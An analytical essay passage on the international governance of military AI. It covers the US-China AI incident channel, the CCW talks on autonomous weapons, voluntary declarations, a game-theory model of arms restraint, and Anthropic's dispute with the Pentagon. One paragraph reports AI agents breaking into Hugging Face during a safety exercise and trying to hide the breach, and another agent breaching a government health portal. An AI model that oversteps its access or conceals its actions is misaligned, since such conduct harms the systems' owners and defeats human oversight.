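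Suppose one navy programs an uncrewed boat to treat any vessel within 500 metres as hostile, and a rival navy programs its own to approach within 400 metres of unknown vessels and photograph them. The first boat would fire on the second even if both worked as designed. An agreement to keep uncrewed boats 1,000 metres apart could prevent this without either navy showing the other its software.

A navy that knew its rival's boats always turned away at 1,000 metres could exploit this rule by using its own boats to push them out of an area. Negotiators might have to add a rule against blocking another vessel's path, just as the 1972 agreement protected ships under surveillance from dangerous manoeuvres. Navies would also have to update the rules as their vehicles changed, and could do so at the yearly meeting.

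Horowitz and Scharre suggested several other confidence-building measures. States could mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognised them, or keep them out of sensitive areas. They could be more open about how they test military AI and develop common testing standards. The nuclear powers could agree to keep strict human control of launch decisions and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

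These measures vary in difficulty. Marking a patrol boat is easy in peacetime, although a navy at war would not want to help the enemy identify its vehicles. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles would require Russia to give up its Poseidon nuclear drone. It would also be hard to establish whether a vehicle was acting autonomously during an incident, because its owner could blame either the software or an operator. Rules on visible behaviour, such as how close vehicles may approach, avoid this problem because they apply whether a person or software is steering.

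### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China had already agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air before they took up AI incidents. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

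The United States and China published almost the same commitments, but the White House called the subject "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The United States said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November.

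The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased Bessent as saying then that the two countries "are establishing" it. He also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. The next round was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and officials had been settling the agenda and participants.

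Civilian AI has already caused the kind of incident the channel is meant to handle. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

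A telephone call would not be enough, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim it was an accident. The claim would be more believable if the caller gave the other side information that helped stop the agents, such as the addresses they were using or a way to shut them down. That information might reveal how the caller's systems worked. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

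According to Triolo, each government would also need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two governments could warn each other. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff to the work. A threshold set too low would produce so many notices that officials might miss an important one, while one set too high could delay the first call until after the victim had begun to retaliate.

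They also have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

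A Chinese commentary republished in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed further matters for the November talks, including when a notice is due, what it must contain and what happens if a side fails to send one. The article on the cargo ship adds that China objects to letting either side decide alone what counts as a serious threat.

Even a well-designed channel fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse contact to show anger, or because its officials do not yet know what happened and are afraid to say anything. One reason to use the channel for minor notices as well as emergencies is that staff who have exchanged such notices for years would find it easier to keep talking in a crisis.

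Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a broader understanding, in which the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

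This would go well beyond Biden's understanding with Xi, because it would cover conventional war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military operations. The military part comes from an American official's description of the conversation, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

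### Do unverifiable promises matter?

Critics of such promises can point out that the latest one specifies little. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, an officer could approve a campaign in the morning and let software choose targets for the rest of the day.

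The operation against the cargo ship would have complied with either reading, because people made every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on what must remain under human control, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

The promise on nuclear use is clearer but requires less of governments. Few leaders would want to hand their most important power to a computer, so most governments would probably keep humans in control without a pledge. If one did decide to automate the decision, outsiders would be unlikely to detect the change in its software. A pledge could do some harm if governments treated it as a solution and gave less attention to AI used to warn of attacks or advise leaders.

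The main reply is that a promise can influence what governments expect of each other even without inspectors. Suppose that in ten years faster missiles have made leaders more afraid of losing control of their forces, and a general proposes an automatic launch system. Opponents inside the government could argue that the system would break a public commitment and encourage rivals to build the same thing. They might still lose, but the pledge would strengthen their case. Each government also gives up almost nothing by making the promise and remains free to use AI elsewhere.

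When relations are poor, it matters that commitments demand little of either government. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that the modest results of September may be close to the most that the relationship allows. McGuire nevertheless thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. If these assessments are right, only weak commitments are available for now, and they are worth having as long as nobody relies on them to prevent a false alarm.

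The reply is more convincing for crisis channels than for pledges. A navy finds out within months whether its rival is using agreed signals and attending meetings, whereas a promise about launch software may go untested for decades. The channel for AI incidents could build a similar record if the two governments used it for minor incidents.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day as the American and Chinese talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired nine months earlier. In China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format for it, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The declaration does not mention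 AI, although one more sentence could have brought Russia into the pledge on human control.

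## Talks on autonomous weapons and responsible military AI

Talks on autonomous weapons involve far more states than the pledges on nuclear use do. They take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties meet in Geneva.

### How the CCW works

The convention itself contains hardly any limits on weapons. Most of the limits are in its five protocols, which cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols but need not accept the others. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it.

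The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If 127 states wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons and one objected, there would be no protocol, even though the objecting state would have been free to stay out of it. That state might object because a treaty that most countries had joined would make its weapons harder to defend in public and harder to sell.

Supporters of the consensus rule can argue that a limit achieves little if the states with the strongest armed forces reject it. The rule gives those states a reason to attend, and it makes any text they accept more likely to influence what they do. But it also prevents the text from being stronger than the most reluctant party allows.

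### How the talks reached an agreed text

The parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any party can attend despite its name. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 it added that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target such a weapon can attack, and how long, how widely and on what scale it operates.

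Later in 2023 the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how the group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The group met formally for ten days a year, while Ukrainian developers can update battlefield software within days.

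Support for treaty negotiations grew quickly towards the end of the talks. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70.

There was less agreement on substance. Liu (2025) wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the key disputes were how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control, and that the group might well fail to resolve them. The group did reach consensus, but only after removing several provisions that most delegations supported.

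The group adopted its report on the last day of its mandate, 4 September 2026. With work unfinished that evening, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom of treating a meeting that runs past midnight as ending on the scheduled day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) therefore dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September.

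### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The September text also emphasises what a system can do. In a UN transcript of the last day, the chair explains that "is capable of" governs the whole definition and that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, bans lasers designed for a particular purpose.

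A definition based on capability makes it harder for a manufacturer to escape a rule by relabelling its product. A drone that can choose and attack targets by itself would count as autonomous even if the manufacturer sold it mainly for reconnaissance. But capability often depends on software, which outsiders cannot see.

The definition also depends on who chooses the target. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A system counts as autonomous if they give it only a category and it selects which objects in that category to attack.

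Suppose an officer sees six tanks on a road and sends drones to destroy them. On this reading, the drones would fall outside the definition because the officer chose the targets. If the officer instead orders the drones to destroy any tank they find within a 20 km square, they would fall inside it because they choose the targets themselves. Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine would fall outside, because a pilot selects the vehicle and the drone guides itself only for the last few hundred metres. Russia's V2U would fall inside if, as Ukrainian specialists believe, it selects its own targets.

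### Prohibitions, restrictions and human control

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text restricts autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explained an earlier draft from July in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC gave most weight to a ban on using autonomous weapons when forces cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.

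Under such a ban, the legality of using a weapon would depend on where and for how long it operates, as well as on the weapon itself. A commander who releases an armed drone for 20 minutes over open sea, where only warships are present, can foresee fairly well what it might hit. If the same drone searches a town for armoured vehicles for six hours, the commander cannot know who will be near those vehicles when it attacks.

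The chair presented the adopted report a few days later, saying that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that it specified how people should exercise them. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, also mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects.

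Human Rights Watch lists what the text lost on the way to consensus, and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- application of the whole of international law, since the text now covers only humanitarian law
- ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

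The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects makes up for part of the last loss, because nobody can foresee the effects of an unpredictable weapon. It does less to replace traceability, which would have given investigators grounds to demand records like those Kreps recommends for decision-support systems.

The ICRC wanted two further limits that were already missing from the July draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a weapon might identify a soldier but fail to detect that the soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. The other would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it.

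States also interpret the remaining text differently. Before it was adopted without a vote, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" only restated duties that each state already had. It also said that human control did not require constant direct control, and that a weapon could act autonomously within limits a person had approved in advance. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. These interpretations could allow a single approval to cover many attacks.

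Austria objected that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for treaty negotiations.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year, as Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating such a treaty.

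Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying a Reuters report. It named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

Russia had argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law already applied to autonomous weapons, that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions, and that the weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law places duties on states and individuals, which leaves it unclear who is responsible when a machine chooses the wrong target.

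China's position is harder to classify. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules for new technology within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the definition it proposed that year requires that the weapon be impossible to stop once started, which would exempt almost any weapon with an off switch. India has called a binding treaty premature and voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 because it considered the CCW the proper forum.

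Delegates spent much of the week on procedure. According to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics that predates the final agreement, Russia objected on the Monday to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The delegates had to continue in informal sessions. The report also says that the ICRC and campaigners asked for a year of negotiations, the United States suggested five years, and France proposed combining binding rules with voluntary ones.

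The parties reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. That decision will again need consensus, so any state that opposes a treaty can wait until then to block it.

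Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, though she admitted that Guterres had wanted more. A News reports that she was also disappointed that the procedural dispute had prevented a review of how well states were complying with the existing protocols. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Campaigners were harsher. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the decision to extend the talks "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Three campaign organisations had warned before the conference, in a joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026), that without a mandate to negotiate a treaty the talks would keep stalling while armies deployed the weapons.

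The earlier mandates give both sides some support. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, had already asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), so the word "elaborate" in the new mandate does not guarantee a treaty. But the group's task has moved from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. Nakamitsu is right that this is progress, though the campaigners are also right that it has not weakened any state's power to prevent binding rules, and armed drones can develop a lot in two years.

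### The General Assembly as an alternative

All 193 members of the United Nations belong to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Votes in favour in the First Committee | Main purpose of the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | Asked the secretary-general to collect states' views |
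| 2024 | 161 | Arranged consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | Urged the expert group to finish its elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | Called for the negotiation of an instrument |

Support has therefore stayed at about the same level while the resolutions have asked for more. Russia has voted against them from the start, and the United States joined it in 2025. The 163 countries in favour far outnumber the 100 or so that backed binding rules in Geneva, partly because the General Assembly has more members than the CCW. A government can also vote for "an instrument" without having decided whether it wants a treaty.

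A majority in the General Assembly can start treaty negotiations and adopt the result, though it cannot impose the treaty on any state. The Assembly did something similar with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so adopting a treaty by majority vote does not always keep a major power out permanently.

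The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a less encouraging example, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The General Assembly launched the negotiations, and 122 states voted for the treaty in 2017. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and China might likewise bind mainly countries that had no plans to build them. Russia has already called talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons counterproductive.

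Even so, a treaty without them could affect companies and allies. A member state could refuse to host banned weapons or export parts for them. Export refusals would matter more for autonomous drones than for nuclear missiles, because drone makers depend on components from many countries. But ordinary electronics would be hard to control, as the Western parts in Russian drones show.

The General Assembly would also allow a wider agenda than the CCW, including police use of autonomous weapons and the danger of escalation. Before the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. Treaty supporters must now choose between moving there soon and waiting until 2028 for a text that Russia and the United States might accept.

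### Voluntary rules for military AI

Some governments have tried to agree on good practice for military AI as a whole, without a treaty. The United States presented a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and opened a revised version for endorsement that November. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members, but not China, Russia or India.

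The declaration consists of ten measures that apply to AI in any military role. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to:

- review the legality of military AI and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses
- test it rigorously throughout its life and define clearly what it is for
- train personnel to know its limits and guard against automation bias
- build in safeguards to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

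These promises address causes of accidents. Officers who know how a warning program fails are less likely to trust a false alarm, and a commander who can switch off a malfunctioning drone can limit the damage. But the declaration does not ban any weapon or provide for inspections, and each government judges its own compliance. Endorsing states met in March 2024 and formed working groups on testing, accountability and oversight, which could at least have made the promises more specific.

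The current American administration has different priorities. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes a 2026 Pentagon strategy that aims to make the latest AI models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. In the strategy, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may not behave as intended. A month leaves little time for the rigorous testing that the declaration describes, particularly testing for rare conditions such as a nuclear crisis.

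The other voluntary effort is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and their declarations are not binding.

| Summit | States that endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
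| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Ariga attributes the decline partly to fear of falling behind rivals. Some governments were also unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing would develop, and did not want to sign principles that might become awkward later. Signatures fell even though the document only set out principles, such as legal compliance and human involvement, with practical steps for carrying them out, so weak wording evidently does not guarantee wide support.

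Ariga suggests that American allies could instead use their place in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes essential equipment for producing advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan have important chip industries. Through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure these supplies, the allies could make access to joint projects depend on common standards for testing and incident reports. These standards could apply to developers before armed forces bought their software.

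But the United States and its allies depend on each other. Ariga notes that allies already rely on American software updates to keep their F-35 fighters ready for combat, and may come to rely on American military AI in the same way. A small country that withheld chipmaking equipment over a testing standard might need those updates more than the United States needed its approval.

### What the rules would do about the most destabilising uses

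The CCW talks are based on humanitarian law, which has no rule against making a nuclear rival fear for its deterrent. Even a strong treaty from these talks would therefore leave much of the danger of escalation in place.

The ICRC has proposed confining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, including missiles, military radars and warships. This limit would spare many civilians. In a war between nuclear powers, though, the missiles might carry nuclear warheads and the radars might warn of nuclear attack. Destroying them could raise the same fear of disarmament as a raid like Spider's Web, even if no civilians were harmed. Rules for protecting civilians therefore need a companion rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces. The nuclear powers would probably have to negotiate that rule among themselves.

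The CCW text and the Political Declaration reach the main destabilising uses to very different degrees.

| Use of AI | CCW text of September 2026 | Political Declaration of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning | Outside, because warning software does not attack anything | Testing and training, but no promise specific to nuclear weapons |
| Drone swarms | Covered if the drones choose their own targets | Legal review, testing and a way to switch them off |
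| Cyber agents | Largely outside a convention on conventional weapons | The same general promises, if armed forces use them |
| Decision support | Outside if a human approves each target | Training against automation bias |

The text would help most with swarms in ordinary combat. Limits on where and for how long they operate would make them less likely to stray across a border or meet a rival's forces unexpectedly. The text would do less to prevent a massacre like the one Aguirre describes. Deliberately killing civilians is already illegal, and another rule on use would not deter a government willing to do it. A limit on building or stockpiling drones that hunt people would make more difference, because preparing for such a massacre takes months. The September text contains neither that limit nor the references to development that might have led to one.

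A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could also push armies towards decision-support systems. An army barred from letting drones choose their own targets might have software propose targets and an officer approve each one within seconds. The drones would then fall outside the treaty's definition, but the problem of hurried review would return. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by specifying what a human must know and have time to check before approving an attack.

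One UN process is broad enough to take up these gaps. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea on military AI and international security, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It covers military AI beyond autonomous weapons, so states can use it to discuss decision support or the risk of escalation. A second resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command also widened the agenda, while the Security Council, as Ariga points out, has debated AI but adopted nothing. These discussions can help governments understand the dangers, but so far they have no mandate from states to write rules.

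## Why rival states hold back from binding limits

The Geneva talks led to two more years of drafting instead of treaty negotiations, although most of the governments involved say they want binding rules. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Each government may want to restrict military AI but fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit the restrictions.

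The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A small game shows when this fear is a good reason to refuse a limit.

### The restraint game

Two rival states each choose whether to restrain a military use of AI or deploy it. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one state, in invented units. The other state faces the same choice.

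| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State deploys** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If its rival deploys, it gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by deploying whatever the other does, so both deploy and get 1, though both would get 3 if they held back. Promising beforehand to hold back does not help, because each state would still gain by breaking the promise.

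Now suppose a lone deployer gets only 2, perhaps because the system is unreliable and endangers its owner. A state that expects its rival to hold back then does better by holding back too. If the probability that its rival holds back is *p*, the state's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from deployment. Restraint is at least as good whenever *p* is 50% or more.

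A promise helps in this second version because it can raise a rival's confidence above 50%. The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches probably fits this version, since few leaders would gain by letting a computer decide.

But states can misjudge each other. Suppose a government would get only 2 from deploying alone, and so prefers mutual restraint, but thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival would get 4 and so would deploy. It then sees at most a 40% chance that the rival will hold back, so it deploys. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can end up in a race this way.

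### Repeated rounds and slow detection

Rivals usually deal with each other for many years, which gives them a reason to keep an agreement even when a state that deploys alone gets a payoff of 4. Suppose they play one round a year, and each holds back until it discovers a breach, after which both deploy permanently. A government's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now, so a government with a δ of 0.9 values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. A government that expects a war soon may have a much lower δ.

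If the rival takes *k* rounds to discover a breach, the violator gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every time. Restraint therefore pays if:

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ [4(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k*] ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^*k*, or δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. If the rival discovers a breach after one round, the discount factor must be at least about 0.33. If discovery takes four rounds, the factor must be at least about 0.76.

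A state in this game has to believe that its rival cares about the future and expects to be caught if it cheats, but it need not believe that the rival means well. Slow detection weakens restraint because the violator enjoys its advantage for longer and discounts the later punishment more heavily.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long detection can take. It came into force in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Western governments suspected this but lacked detailed evidence until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A 14-year delay would raise the required discount factor in the game to 0.92.

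Military AI could be hard to detect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often technically identical, so checking a limit would mean looking into a state's military and economic secrets. A government may therefore have to choose between detecting violations slowly and accepting inspections it considers dangerous.

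### Four obstacles in the game

Real rivals face further obstacles, and each changes one part of the game. The next table shows how patient a government must be to keep the agreement when cheating takes four years to detect.

| Change to the game | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Each state thinks it is 75% likely to be ahead | 0.84 |
| A lone deployer gets 10 instead of 4 | 0.94 |
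| The agreement has a 10% chance of lapsing each year | 0.84 |
| One state gets only 1.5 from mutual restraint | 0.96 for that state |

Uncertainty over who would lead a race can leave both states with less to fear from the collapse of an agreement. Suppose the leader gets 3 a year and the other state loses 1, so the average is still the original payoff of 1. A state that thinks it is 75% likely to lead expects 2 a year from the race. Both states can think this at the same time, although at least one must be wrong.

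In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities is more dangerous than the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people). She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety. The game supports Kreps on openness, but it gives no reason to think a faster race would be open.

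The more a state expects to gain by deploying alone, the more patient it must be to hold back. Official strategies suggest that the major powers expect to gain a lot. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively to preserve American military pre-eminence. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment.

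China has called for restraint in military AI while planning to develop it faster. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders recommended that the five-year plan for 2026–30 speed up development of uncrewed and "intelligent" combat forces. In a white paper on arms control the next month, the government urged countries to be prudent with military AI. China may want mutual restraint but fear being the only one to hold back, or it may hope to restrain its rivals and then deploy military AI itself. Public documents cannot show which motive it has.

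Russia publishes less about its plans, but in 2025 it set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems.

Governments may be overestimating what AI will give them. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and vary how it delivers its weapons. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so if they expect a large advantage, a small real one will not restrain them.

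A state gains less from keeping an agreement if its rival may soon abandon it. If there is a 10% chance each year that both return to deployment, a government has to multiply its discount factor (the weight it gives next year's benefits relative to this year's) by 0.9, so it must be more patient for keeping the agreement to be worthwhile.

The United States gave rivals reason to fear that it would abandon binding limits when it stopped endorsing the REAIM declarations in 2026. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, attributes the change to the Trump administration, and adds that neither the United States nor China seems willing to give up a technological advantage as a precaution. Chinese policy does not depend on elections in the same way, but China had dropped its support one summit earlier. A treaty can make withdrawal slower and more embarrassing, but it cannot prevent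 it, as the end of the INF Treaty shows.

A freeze benefits the state that is ahead more than the state that is behind. Suppose mutual restraint gives the leader a payoff of 4.5 and the other state 1.5. The leader has no reason to cheat, since deploying alone would give it only 4, but the other state would need a discount factor of at least 0.96 to comply. If the leader transferred 1.5 to the other state in some other form, both would get 3 and the requirement would fall back to 0.76. The United States could, for instance, offer China easier access to advanced chips in return for a limit, but it would be reluctant to because the same chips could help China catch up.

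### Companies as an obstacle and a brake

The game treats each state as a single player, but governments depend on companies for much of their military AI. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that a government cannot both get the most out of private experts and fully control them. Strict control reduces the expertise that made the companies useful. Without control, companies may refuse to develop what the government wants, or let a rival state obtain the technology.

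They distinguish four ways in which governments handle this:

- **Collaborative capacity-building:** the state and companies pool their resources.
- **Soft regulation:** the state relies mainly on voluntary guidelines and leaves companies free to innovate quickly.
- **Centralised capacity-building:** the state develops its own expertise so that it can do without the companies.
- **Hard regulation:** the state imposes binding rules or contract terms and punishes violations.

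Rapid technological change encourages soft regulation because officials know less than the companies do, while rivalry between major powers encourages tighter control. Johansen and Kruck expect hard regulation when both pressures are strong. They find that the United States has moved through all four approaches in the order above. A government that struggles to control its own suppliers will also find it hard to assure a rival that those suppliers will respect a limit.

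Investors have their own reasons to resist limits. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, writing on the ICRC's blog in December 2024, reported that venture capital funds had invested about $130 billion in military technology start-ups since 2021. Nearly 90% of start-ups fail, so the funds need large and fast returns from the rest. Schwarz says they lobby governments and hire former officials and officers to encourage favourable policies. They could use the same methods to oppose limits, but this does not show that they have changed any government's position in arms control talks.

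A company can also slow down its own government. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After negotiations failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in March 2026, barring it from Pentagon contracts.

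Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first, which was made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the second designation covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it.

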